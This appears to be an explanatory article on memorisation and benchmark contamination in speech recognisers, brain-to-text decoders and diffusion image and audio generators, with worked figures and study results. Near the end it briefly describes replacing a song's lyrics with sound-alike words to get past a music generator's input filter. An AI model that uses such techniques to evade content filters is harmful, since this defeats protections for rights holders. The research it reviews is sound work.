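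To find out how the models do this, the researchers compared the models' internal activity on clips with the two kinds of added audio. They averaged the difference over 22 clips to get a pattern that they could add or remove while a model was running. Removing it from one layer almost eliminated the reproduced errors in Cohere, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet. Their word error rates got worse against the original references but improved by 25–40% against the corrected transcripts. Adding the pattern to clips in a stock voice raised Canary-Qwen's rate from 1% to 11%, with smaller increases for the other two. Random patterns of the same strength had no effect. So in these three models, a response to how VoxPopuli sounds causes much of the behaviour. The same method had a partial effect on Granite Speech and none on Phi-4, and it garbled the output of Higgs Audio.

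Results on the real recordings from June 2026 are less clear-cut. The researchers prepared these recordings in the same way as VoxPopuli and found the same kinds of reference error. On VoxPopuli, the six leading recognisers reproduced 22.1% of the errors on average, compared with 4.7% for the other five. On the new recordings, the averages were 14.5% and 10.7%, so most of the gap disappeared. This would be expected if the leaders' tendency to reproduce errors were specific to the published benchmark.

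But every recogniser reproduced at least 7% of the errors in recordings that it can't have been trained on. Phi-4 did so as often as on VoxPopuli, and Kimi-Audio reproduced 14%, compared with 3% on VoxPopuli. Some reference errors may be easy to make independently, for example when a word is hard to hear, and some flagged "errors" may be correct. The new recordings may contain more of both kinds than VoxPopuli does. The 18–30% agreement on VoxPopuli therefore includes some that was not caused by having seen the benchmark.

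The results for silenced numbers are also mixed. Cohere's rate fell from 18.5% on the old parliamentary recordings to 7.4% on the new ones, but the other five leaders' rates changed by about 3 points or less.

### Training on test clips and training on similar clips

In the version of VoxPopuli distributed by Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion. The leading recognisers reproduced 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the others, so speaker overlap does not seem to explain why they reproduce errors. Familiarity with the setting could still matter, because speeches from the same chamber probably share microphones, room acoustics and audio processing.

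The amount of training data may also matter. Most of the recognisers with high rates had trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Qwen3-ASR trained on 40 million. Perhaps the benchmark's own training recordings have more influence in a smaller collection because they make up a larger share of it. But these models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the amount of data affects the rates.

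Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), also at Hume AI, reported a first version of these tests in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* and called the results evidence of "audio-level memorization". A month later, Lebryk and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the cause could be leaked test data, memorisation, developers choosing the model version that scores best on the benchmark, or something else.

The caution is justified because a recogniser can reproduce reference errors without having trained on the test clips. VoxPopuli's official training set was prepared in the same way as its test set. If the training transcripts also leave out the opening thanks, a recogniser can learn to start the transcript of a speech that opens this way at "Mr President", and it will then make the same omission on a test clip it has never met. In that case, the recogniser has generalised a pattern of omission in the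 benchmark's transcripts.

An error peculiar to a single clip would be better evidence of memorisation. In the clip about the draft budget, the speaker says "more than one thousand six hundred amendments", but the reference has "more than 1 amendments". Four recognisers wrote "1" or "one". This error is hard to explain from the audio, but even here the recognisers may have learned a general habit rather than memorised the clip. The number appears in European Union documents as "1 600", with a space. If the software that prepared the dataset cut such numbers off at the space, the training transcripts would contain the same mistake.

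To find out why a recogniser reproduces the benchmark's errors, someone would have to train two copies of it on the official training set and add the test clips to only one. Errors that only that copy reproduced would come from memorisation, and those that both reproduced would come from patterns learned from similar data.

An audit of Swiss German speech recognition comes closest to this experiment. The recogniser has to turn dialect speech into written Standard German, so several transcripts can be correct. For example, a speaker may use the perfect tense, "hat gemacht", where the reference has the simple past, "machte". *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* attributes only 13.8 points of its main model's 25.6% word error rate to real mistakes, and most of the rest to acceptable differences in wording. A recogniser can therefore improve its score a great deal by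 learning the usual phrasing of the benchmark's reference transcripts.

In the audit, training Whisper on the benchmark's own test set cut its word error rate on 200 test items from 25.68% to 13.88%. Phi-4, trained in the same way, reached 3.9%. The audit's model trained on 1,367 hours of separate material scored 25.60%, and the audit puts the gain without test-set training at 0.08 points. This figure is too low because the 25.60% comes from all 5,750 test items, on which the unmodified Whisper scored 28.56%. The separate material therefore lowered the error rate by about 3 points.

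Training on data that resemble a test may lower the error rate almost as much as training on the test itself. The audit cites a recogniser that scored 12.1% on a different Swiss German test without training on any of that test's sentences. About half of the recogniser's training data came from the research group that had made the test, and used the same transcription conventions. The audit estimates that this cut the error rate by 46%, as much as training Whisper on the test items did. The two results come from different tests and different versions of Whisper, so the match may be a coincidence.

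The audit's experiment also mixes the two effects, because a model trained on the test items learns both the answers and the authors' phrasing. Training on half of the test set and scoring the halves separately would have shown how much of the 12-point improvement carried over to unseen items. Phi-4's 3.9% looks mostly like recall, since knowing the authors' phrasing would hardly be enough to predict almost every word of the references.

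### A Turkish recogniser that won the public tests

Training on data that resembles a benchmark can also make a recogniser worse on other speech. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) reports this effect in a smaller version of Whisper, which Gündüz adapted to Turkish with 997 hours of speech chosen to resemble the public test sets of a community leaderboard. The model ranked first on two of the three public sets and on the overall average. On MediaSpeech, which consists of clips from news channels, its word error rate was 9.02%, compared with 11.93% for the best unmodified version of Whisper.

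The leaderboard also has a private set of about 18 hours, described by its maintainer as noisy real-world recordings. The model came fourth on this set with 12.82%, behind three unmodified versions of Whisper. The best of these scored 11.35%. The one Gündüz had started from scored 11.87%, so the extra training had made the model worse on these recordings.

Only the maintainer can run the private test, and its contents are unpublished, so Gündüz treated the result as a warning and looked for confirmation elsewhere. Another team had taken 100 sentences from FLEURS-TR, a public set of read Turkish speech, and produced versions with added noise and audio compression, giving 20 conditions in all. The starting model's word error rate averaged 10.92% across these conditions. The leaderboard winner's averaged 13.49%, even though it had trained on 8.3 hours of FLEURS recordings. Four related models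 that Gündüz had trained also did worse than the starting model.

Gündüz's own checks had missed the problem. One check used 120 clips meant to stand in for the private set. On these, a later version of the adapted model scored 7.52% and the starting model 8.00%. On the other team's test, that version scored 12.24% and the starting model 10.92%. Holding the 120 clips back from training was not enough, because they came from one of the collections that also supplied training data.

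This outcome differs from the one in VoxPopuli, where the leading recognisers mostly returned to faithful transcription once the audio no longer sounded like the benchmark. It is not inevitable. A later model, trained from a larger version of Whisper on a more varied mixture, had about the same error rate on FLEURS-TR as that version of Whisper (8.16% against 8.26%). In an experiment on Kazakh, narrow training raised the error rate on other kinds of speech by 2.23 points for one design of recogniser and lowered it by 3.46 points for another.

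### Private recordings and public warnings

In May 2026, Hugging Face added private English recordings to the Open ASR Leaderboard. They include scripted and conversational speech in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. The recordings guard better against training on the test clips themselves than against training on similar clips, because their suppliers, Appen and DataoceanAI, also sell speech data to developers.

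Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, raised this objection under the announcement and asked for a way to propose open datasets made by researchers without a sales team. The maintainers had asked the two companies not to supply the test recordings to clients, and they hope that having two suppliers will limit the advantage of training on data from either one. The default ranking leaves out the private sets, but users can add them and see how the order changes.

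Lebryk and colleagues recommend testing on speakers or dates that are absent from the training data, and on private recordings. The leaderboard now also has a "Benchmark fitting" tab, which they announced in the article they wrote with Eric Bezzam of Hugging Face. The tab shows how often each recogniser reproduces VoxPopuli's reference errors and how well the recogniser switches spelling between datasets. However, both measures use public recordings, and the company Artificial Analysis has published corrected VoxPopuli transcripts. A developer could therefore lower a recogniser's rate of reproduced errors by training it on the corrected test set.

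## Decoding sentences from brain recordings when the sentences repeat

In a typical experiment, a person hears or reads sentences while sensors record their brain activity, and a generative model then writes out each sentence from the recording. Researchers hope that such systems will one day let people with severe paralysis communicate without surgery. The brain recording is a much weaker signal than the audio a speech recogniser works from, so memorised sentences can contribute far more to the model's output.

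Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields with sensors around the head and gives a cleaner signal. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and is too slow to separate individual words. All three methods are expensive, so researchers often present the same few stories to every participant. If they divide the recordings at random into training and test data, the same sentences end up in both.

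### NeuSpeech on familiar and new sentences

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *NeuSpeech*, adapted the speech recogniser Whisper to MEG. They replaced its first layer to take in the sensor signals, then trained the part that processes the input and left the part that writes the text unchanged. In their main dataset, 27 people listened to four short stories, most of them twice in two identical sessions. This gave 29,174 recordings of only 661 different sentences, or about 44 per sentence. They assigned 80% of the recordings to training at random, so practically every test sentence was also in the training data.

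They scored the output with BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU-1 is the share of output words that also occur in the correct sentence, counting each word at most as often as it occurs there. If the output is shorter than the correct sentence, a penalty lowers the score:

> BLEU-1 = 100 × (matching words ÷ output words) × e^(1 − correct length ÷ output length)

For longer outputs the last factor is 1. Suppose the correct sentence is "the boys ran down to the river before dark" and the output is "the man went down to the shop". Four of the seven output words match and the penalty is 0.75, so the score is 43, even though the meaning is wrong. In practice, researchers add up the counts over the whole test set.

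On the random split, NeuSpeech scored about 60. Yang and colleagues also tried three stricter splits:

| Left out of training | Test sentences in the training data | BLEU-1 | BLEU-1 with noise as input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's second session | Yes | 53.16 | 0.0 |
| One of the four stories | No | 6.91 | 0.0 |
| A random 10% of the sentences | No | 6.54 | 0.0 |

(The paper's introduction also gives 53.16 as the score on a different, Dutch dataset, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

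Holding out a session tests whether the model can decode a new recording of a sentence from its training data. To score well, the model only has to identify which of the 661 sentences the person heard. Some of its mistakes on the Dutch dataset look like wrong choices from that dataset's 360 sentences. For example, when the person heard a sentence about a company's anniversary party, the model output a fluent sentence about a skinny drunk avoiding a bouncer.

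Yang and colleagues write that NeuSpeech significantly outperformed random baselines on new sentences, but the zeros in the last column are very easy to beat. A model trained on MEG wrote almost nothing when given noise, and BLEU penalises short outputs heavily. An older model they ran for comparison produced stock sentences such as "It was a long time since I had seen him in the flesh". It scored 9.21 on the random split, which is higher than NeuSpeech's score on new sentences.

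The noise test also doesn't rule out that the model recognised sentences by the length of their MEG clips. Each clip was as long as its sentence, so length alone could identify many of the 661 sentences. Yang and colleagues matched the noise to the length of the clips, but a model trained on MEG may not respond to noise as it does to MEG. A better control would be a second model trained and tested on noise of matching lengths.

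### Teacher forcing and models trained on noise

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a control of this kind on EEG. They used ZuCo, a collection of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences, and an earlier design that connects an EEG encoder to a pretrained text model. They trained one copy on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each copy on both. This control removes the entire signal, whereas silencing a number in a speech recording removes one word.

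They also tested the effect of teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct previous tokens at each step of a sentence. Developers normally do this during training, and it speeds up learning. In real use nobody knows the correct sentence, so the model has to continue from its own output, and one wrong word can lead to more.

Earlier studies had left teacher forcing on during testing. The model is then given the correct preceding words and only has to predict the next one, which a language model can often do without any brain data. For a sentence saying that Joseph H. Ball "was an American politician", the copy trained and tested on noise wrote "was an American actor". It got three of the four words right because it was given the correct text before each one.

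The table gives BLEU-1 scores for the version built on BART, one of three text models tested.

| Training input | Test input | Continuing from its own words | Given the correct previous words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, while replacing the EEG with noise made no meaningful difference. Without teacher forcing, the word error rate was above 100%, meaning that the model made more errors than there were words in the correct text. It began many outputs with "He was", and for one film review it wrote about somebody's election to the US House of Representatives.

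Jo and colleagues divided the data by sentence, so leaked test sentences cannot explain these scores. The models ignored the recordings and learned what the training text was generally like. Jo and colleagues call this memorising patterns, but it differs from memorising test items, and a clean split would not have revealed it.

Later work supports the finding. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ZuCo and found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists noise baselines and testing without teacher forcing among recommended practices.

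### Splitting by participant or by story

Testing on people who were absent from the training data doesn't help if they heard the same stories as the people in it. *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of splitting fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. It scored each model on its split's test set, on that test set with the brain input shuffled, and on an additional set with no overlap.

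| Split | BLEU-1 on its own test set | With no overlap | Own test set, shuffled input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 50.24 | 16.96 | 48.48 |
| By participant | 49.56 | 18.43 | 47.39 |
| By story | 26.37 | 23.31 | 20.18 |
| By participant and story | 22.83 | 21.64 | 18.21 |

Splitting the data by participant inflated the score almost as much as splitting it at random. The same happened with EEG, where scores were 51–58 when the data were split by participant and 23–24 when both the people and the text were new.

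The scores with shuffled input are puzzling because even a model that has memorised every story needs some cue to select the right passage, and a shuffled recording should not provide one. The model may have received the correct previous words, as in teacher forcing, or the shuffling may have left a clue such as the length of the recording. In either case, a score near 50 required very little information from the brain.

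With new text, shuffling lowered the score by 4–6 points, so the models probably made some use of the recordings. The models trained on overlapping splits did worse on new text than those trained on splits without overlap. One likely reason is that the validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training, also overlapped with the training data, so memorisation kept improving the validation score.

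Yin and colleagues require both the participants and the text in the test set to be new. Whether the participants need to be new depends on the intended use. A device for one patient could reasonably train on that patient's own recordings, and the appropriate test would then be to split the data by story. New text is necessary for any system meant to let people say something new.

### Accuracy on new text

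*LibriBrain* (2025) describes more than 50 hours of MEG recorded while one volunteer listened to Sherlock Holmes audiobooks. It states that no complete non-invasive system had yet achieved a word error rate below 100%. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025) reached 88% with these recordings in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*.

Their system cuts the MEG signal at the start of each word and scores each of 250 common words by how well it fits the segment. A language model then helps choose a word sequence that fits these scores and reads like English, and it fills in words outside the list. The full procedure scored 25 on BLEU-1, compared with 15 when the input was noise and 7 for randomly chosen words. The brain data therefore added about 10 points, and the language model produced much of the rest.

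On the dataset with 661 sentences, the method scored 18, while random words scored 4. Jayalath and colleagues quote a score of 5 for NeuSpeech on the same split, where a random baseline in an earlier paper scored 6. The new method is therefore an improvement, but it still gets about nine words in ten wrong, which is far from usable.

The noise baseline does not control for another possible overlap. The Sherlock Holmes stories are widely available online, and the language models that choose and fill in words were probably trained on them. Noise gives a language model no useful starting point, but a few correctly decoded words might lead it to reproduce the original sentence from memory. Memorised transcripts made little measurable difference to speech recognisers, but here the signal is much weaker and the language model has more influence. Testing on newly written stories would show how much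 recall contributes.

The system also needs to know when each word begins, which a patient's silent speech would not reveal. Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *The Semantic Bottleneck*, avoid the need for word timings by mapping the MEG response to a whole sentence onto a representation of its meaning, then turning that into text. They report better sentence-level results than earlier methods. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) uses two controls on a benchmark of 100 sentences. One runs the language model without brain evidence, and the other replaces each MEG segment with noise of the same average and spread.

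Decoding works much better when people type the sentences. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. Their model, Brain2Qwerty, got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. It perfectly decoded some sentences that were absent from its training data. In *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, Dolan (2026) reports an error rate of 29% with MEG for the version published in *Nature Neuroscience*.

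Most words in those sentences had still occurred in training. In a version without the final language model, the error rate was 68% on words absent from the training data, compared with 38% for correctly typed characters overall. Lévy and colleagues note that the unseen words also tended to be rare, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. The model often confused neighbouring keys, which suggests that it mainly decodes finger movements. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well heard sentences can be decoded, and many paralysed patients could not use it in this form.

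### Information about speech in the recordings

The controls refute the claim that the early systems could write out any sentence from a brain recording, but they do not rule out that the recordings contain information about language. Jo and colleagues' models ignored the EEG, but a better model might use it. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that a text output can come from picking among candidates, transcribing exact words or reconstructing meaning, and that each needs a different test.

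Decoding works best when the model picks from a set of candidates. Lévy and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model matched MEG recordings to segments of speech. The correct segment was among its top ten choices up to 41% of the time, far above chance. In a newer test, a model uses the recordings in *LibriBrain100* (2026) to rank 50 common words, such as "she", "not" and "time". *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) found that an earlier model gave some words informative scores but never ranked them in the top ten, so the signal can contain information about a word that the model never outputs.

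The evidence from EEG is weaker. Jayalath and colleagues identified words in one EEG dataset at rates significantly above chance, but only after adding higher-quality MEG recordings to the training data. Zhang and colleagues recorded two people over eight days as they silently recalled sentences they had just read, repeating each sentence 4 or 16 times. They measured the correlation between a model's representation of the EEG and a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning. The best model reached 0.17, compared with 0.07 for noise.

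That result comes from a split by session, in which the test sentences had also occurred in training. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the repetitions with new sentences, the correlation fell to about the level of noise. They attribute this to the instability of EEG, which repetition helps to average out, but a model that recognises only familiar sentences would give the same result. All eight models have the same noise scores as on ZuCo to two decimal places, even though the sentences are different, so the researchers may not have rerun the noise test.

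Comparing the recordings directly suggests that the signal is weak. Two recordings of the same person on different days had a similarity score of 18.3% when the sentence was the same and 17.7% when it was different. Between the two people, recordings of different sentences were slightly more alike than recordings of the same sentence. Adding sentences to the training data improved the model's results only if those sentences were also in the test set.

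## Copying and generalising in image and sound generators

Researchers can mark a brain decoder's output right or wrong because it should match the sentence the person heard, but an image generator that starts from random noise has no correct answer. Its pictures should look as if they came from the same source as its training images, without being those images. Copying is therefore a failure in itself, and the usual testing on held-out items often does not reveal it. However, researchers can work out what a diffusion model, a common kind of generator, would do if it fitted its training data perfectly.

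### Generating an image by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, developers take an image from the training set, add random noise to every pixel and have a neural network estimate the original. They repeat this with many images and at many noise levels, from barely visible to so strong that nothing of the image remains. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error of its estimates.

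The trained model generates an image by running the network repeatedly, starting from pure noise. The network's first estimate of the clean image is a blur, because almost any image could have produced the noise. The program moves the noisy image part of the way towards this estimate, which leaves a little less noise, and runs the network again. The estimates become sharper as the noise decreases, and after perhaps 100 or 200 steps the image is clean.

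### Why a perfect fit reproduces the training data

Suppose the training items are y₁ to y_N, and the network receives a noisy item x. The noise has a standard deviation of σ. The network cannot know which item x came from, so write pᵢ for the probability that it was yᵢ. If the network answers f, its expected squared error is

> p₁(f − y₁)² + p₂(f − y₂)² + … + p_N(f − y_N)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + p_N y_N. The best answer is thus an average of the training items, weighted by probability.

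Since training uses every item equally often, pᵢ depends only on how likely the noise was to turn yᵢ into x. For noise that follows a bell curve, this is proportional to exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²), where dᵢ is the distance between x and yᵢ. Dividing by the total, so that the weights add up to one, gives the perfect denoiser that Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, analyse:

> f(x) = Σ yᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²) ÷ Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²)

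When σ is very large, all the weights are nearly equal and the result is the plain average of the training set, but when σ is very small, the nearest item has practically all the weight.

The same formula works for single numbers. Suppose the training set is 1, 4 and 10, and the generator starts at 12 with a noise level of 10. Its first prediction is 5.9. After each prediction, the generator lowers the noise level and reduces its distance from the prediction in the same proportion. Lowering the noise level from 10 to 3 leaves 30% of the distance between 12 and 5.9, so the generator moves to 7.7.

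| Noise level σ | Current value | Weight of 1 | Weight of 4 | Weight of 10 | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12.0 | 24% | 32% | 44% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 6% | 36% | 58% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0% | 7% | 93% | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 8.9 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0 |

When the noise level reaches zero, the generator outputs 10. Other starting values lead to 1 or 4, but almost none lead to a number outside the training set. Many other kinds of model can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that a diffusion model cannot do both, because the model with the lowest possible training error is the one that copies its training data.

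The formula also shows how duplicates affect the output. If the training set contained the number 4 ten times, its weight would be ten times as large, and the run in the table would end at 4 instead of 10. A text prompt can also pull the output towards a single training item, because the perfect denoiser then averages only the items that fit the prompt, and a detailed caption may fit just one.

### Two networks trained on different faces

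Real networks only approximate this formula. Kaiser and Kollmann imitate the networks' errors by blurring the training data, which spreads each item over a small range of possible items. With a blur of 1, the run in the table ends at about 8.0, which is not in the training set.

Whether 8 is a good result depends on where the training numbers came from. A generator that produced only random noise would also never copy anything. Marion and Wu therefore distinguish novelty (the outputs are not copies) from fidelity (the outputs resemble real data). A model generalises if it achieves both, so its errors must result in plausible new images.

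Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested whether a model's images depend on the particular examples it was trained on. They trained one network on each of two non-overlapping sets of photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, then used both networks to generate images from the same random noise.

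With 1 to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of photographs from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training photograph but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, which did not resemble the photographs in either set.

This is unusually direct evidence of generalisation, because the researchers replaced all 100,000 items in the training data and the output hardly changed. The counterfactual test of memorisation removes only one item.

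Two networks of the same design could agree because they make the same mistakes, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used artificial images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser would do. The networks came close to the best denoiser on images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, and did less well on some other kinds. The networks remove noise by keeping wave-like patterns that follow the outlines in an image and suppressing the rest. This suits photographs, but they do it even where another method would work better.

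The amount of data needed also varies. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and generated 500 images with each model. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance from a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

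| Training images | Copies among 500 generated images |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

Larger networks need more data before they stop copying, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports for CIFAR-10 and for pictures of churches. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same with scientific data. Increasing the training set from 512 to 1,024 examples raised the share of new outputs from 34% to 100% for a smaller network and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. These networks all had the same amount of training, so those with less data were trained on each example more times. The amount of data needed to stop copying therefore depends partly on the length of training. When Majhi and Bagchi trained a model on 1,000 images for three times as long, it produced 24 copies instead of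 2.

### Why copying starts late in training

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, separated the effects of training set size and training time. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces from CelebA and generated 10,000 images at various points during training. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

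For their standard network, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the training set. With large training sets, copies began to appear much later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Developers who stop training between the two points get good images without copies. By the same figures, with fewer than about 330 training images, copying would start before image quality stopped improving.

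Copying started later with larger training sets even when Bonnaire and colleagues had networks process their whole training set at every step. After a given number of steps, every network had processed each of its images the same number of times, so the delay did not arise just because images in larger sets are repeated less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the perfect denoiser, whose output at low noise levels changes abruptly from one training image to the next. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first and take much longer to learn such abrupt changes.

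Marion and Wu found the same proportional delay on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 to 16,384 images. Larger networks started copying earlier but also produced better images before that point. A simple ratio of network size to data cannot explain both effects. Marion and Wu regard the question of why commercial-scale models rarely copy as largely settled, since copying would take more training than is practical.

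That is plausible for a typical image, but both experiments used small pictures and modest datasets, and neither examined images that occur many times in the training data. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), however, describes whether diffusion models truly generalise as an unresolved question.

### Resemblance that falls short of copying

A generated image can depend on the training data without being a copy. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between separately trained networks, but followed it throughout training, using 15 networks and sets of 1,024 faces. At first, the images that different networks made from the same noise became more alike. The images then began to diverge, while the networks were still getting better at removing noise from faces they had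 not seen.

Developers often stop training when the error on held-out images is lowest. By that point in this experiment, some generated faces had features that closely resembled those in the nearest training photograph, although the rest of the face was different. The one-third rule classified fewer than one image in 1,000 as a copy. Stopping at this point therefore prevents obvious copying, but the images may still reveal something about individuals in the training data.

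Kaiser and Kollmann found a related effect in larger models trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. With longer training, the models became better at removing noise from training images than from held-out ones. The difference was greatest at intermediate noise levels, which is also where *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) locates most memorisation. The example with three numbers suggests why. At a noise level of 10, all three numbers still have considerable weight, but at 0.3 only one does, so the choice between 4 and 10 happens between those levels.

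### Copied sounds in TANGO

Diffusion models can also generate sound, usually by working on a compressed representation such as a spectrogram, a picture that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) searched for copies in the output of TANGO, a model that generates ten-second clips from written descriptions. Its main training set, AudioCaps, has about 45,000 captioned clips, which is small enough to search completely.

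The researchers generated one clip from each training caption and looked for its closest match in the training set in two ways. The first compared coarse spectrograms of 16 frequency bands. The second used CLAP, a network that converts a sound into 512 numbers so that sounds with similar meanings get similar numbers. Both methods scored each pair of clips by cosine similarity.

Some sounds resemble almost everything, so ranking clips by raw similarity would produce many false candidates for copying. The researchers therefore subtracted from each clip's score half of its average similarity to its five closest matches in an unrelated collection. Suppose a generated clip of rain scores 0.9 against its best training match and averages 0.8 against its five closest unrelated clips, while a dog's bark scores 0.8 and 0.3. The adjusted scores are 0.5 for the rain and 0.65 for the bark, so the bark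 is the better candidate despite its lower raw score.

They then checked the highest-scoring pairs by hand. A pair counted as a replication only if both clips contained nearly identical complex patterns of sound, which excluded steady noise and constant tones. They also trained two versions of TANGO on parts of AudioCaps to see how copying depends on the amount of data.

| Training clips | Pairs checked per method | Replications found |
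| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | – | Over 90% of generated clips |
| 5,000 | 178 | 31 with spectrograms, 28 with CLAP, 2 of them in both |
| About 45,000 | 2,278 | About a dozen with each method |

Copying fell sharply as the training set grew, much as it did with images. Bralios and colleagues put the rate for the full model at roughly 5–10 per 10,000 training samples. Two dozen replications in 45,000 clips would be about 5 per 10,000, at the lower end of that range.

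The true number could be higher, because with 5,000 training clips the two methods found 31 and 28 replications, with only 2 in common. If they had been independent searches for the same thing, that overlap would imply about 430 replications in total (31 × 28 ÷ 2). This estimate is very rough and probably too high, since one method looks for similar sound patterns and the other for similar meanings, but it still suggests that both methods missed many cases. Prompting with training captions, on the other hand, raises the measured rate, because these captions are the descriptions most likely to make the model reproduce a particular clip.

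Most of the replications from the full model were partial. Examples on *Generation or Replication*, the demonstration page from MERL, the Mitsubishi research laboratory where the work was done, mostly share the timing of events with a training clip. For the prompt "A person sneezing", the closest match by spectrogram was a loud burp, and the closest by CLAP was a child's sneeze. Among 45,000 short clips, some will contain a similar sound at the same moment by chance. Running the same search on real clips held out of the training data would show how often this happens, but the paper reports no such comparison.

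The researchers also found 276 groups of very similar clips within AudioCaps itself, and confirmed by hand that 88 of these groups, containing 257 clips, were duplicates. Some came from different YouTube videos with the same opening sound effects. None of the replications they found involved these clips, even though duplicates should be the easiest to copy. Perhaps three or so copies per group were too few to have an effect. The researchers searched only the training portion, so some test clips could also be duplicates of training clips.

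### Steering a generator away from its training data

Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models through Anti-Memorization Guidance*, tried to prevent copying without retraining the model. They used Stable Audio Open, whose weights and training data are public. During generation, their method repeatedly estimates what the finished clip will sound like and finds the most similar training clip. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the method weakens the influence of the prompt and steers generation away from both the training clip's caption and its sound.

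The researchers tested the method on 60 examples chosen as likely to trigger memorisation. Average similarity to the training data, measured with CLAP, fell from 0.69 to 0.40. Steering away from the training clip's sound accounted for nearly all of the drop, lowering similarity to 0.41 when used without the other two techniques.

The improvement came with a much weaker match between the sound and the prompt, which fell from 0.32 to 0.14, although the paper's abstract describes the method as preserving the prompt's meaning. The method uses CLAP to decide when to intervene, so a lower CLAP score is partly guaranteed. Measured with MERT, a separate network for analysing music, similarity fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. The method also has to search the training data during generation, and it does not remove memorised material from the model's weights.

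*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that few developers of music generators measure copying. Of the 105 entries in its tables of systems, 43 list the training data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. The developers of the song generator YuE did publish a memorisation analysis with the model. The developers of MusicGen gave their model excerpts from its training recordings and counted how often it continued them as in the original. This tests whether the model can complete a training recording when given part of it, which is a narrower question than whether it copies in ordinary use.

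Input filters may not prevent copying. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe attacks that replace the lyrics of a well-known song with different words that sound the same. The new words get past a filter that checks for the original lyrics, but the generator still associates their sounds with the song.

In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled that Suno, a commercial song generator, had infringed the rights in six compositions. The judgment, which is not final, covered the copies made for training, memorisation in two versions of the model, and the songs the models produced.

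### Quality scores that reward copying

Developers usually compare image generators by their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. A network called Inception converts each real and generated image into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. FID then compares the averages of these numbers (μ) and the way they vary together (their covariance, Σ) in the real set r and the generated set g:

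> FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For single numbers, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

Suppose the real data are again 1, 4 and 10, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.7. A generator that copies all three equally often gets a distance of 0, a perfect score. A generator that produces 2, 5 and 9 has an average of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 2.9, and gets a distance of about 0.9. The score therefore penalises the second generator for producing new values.

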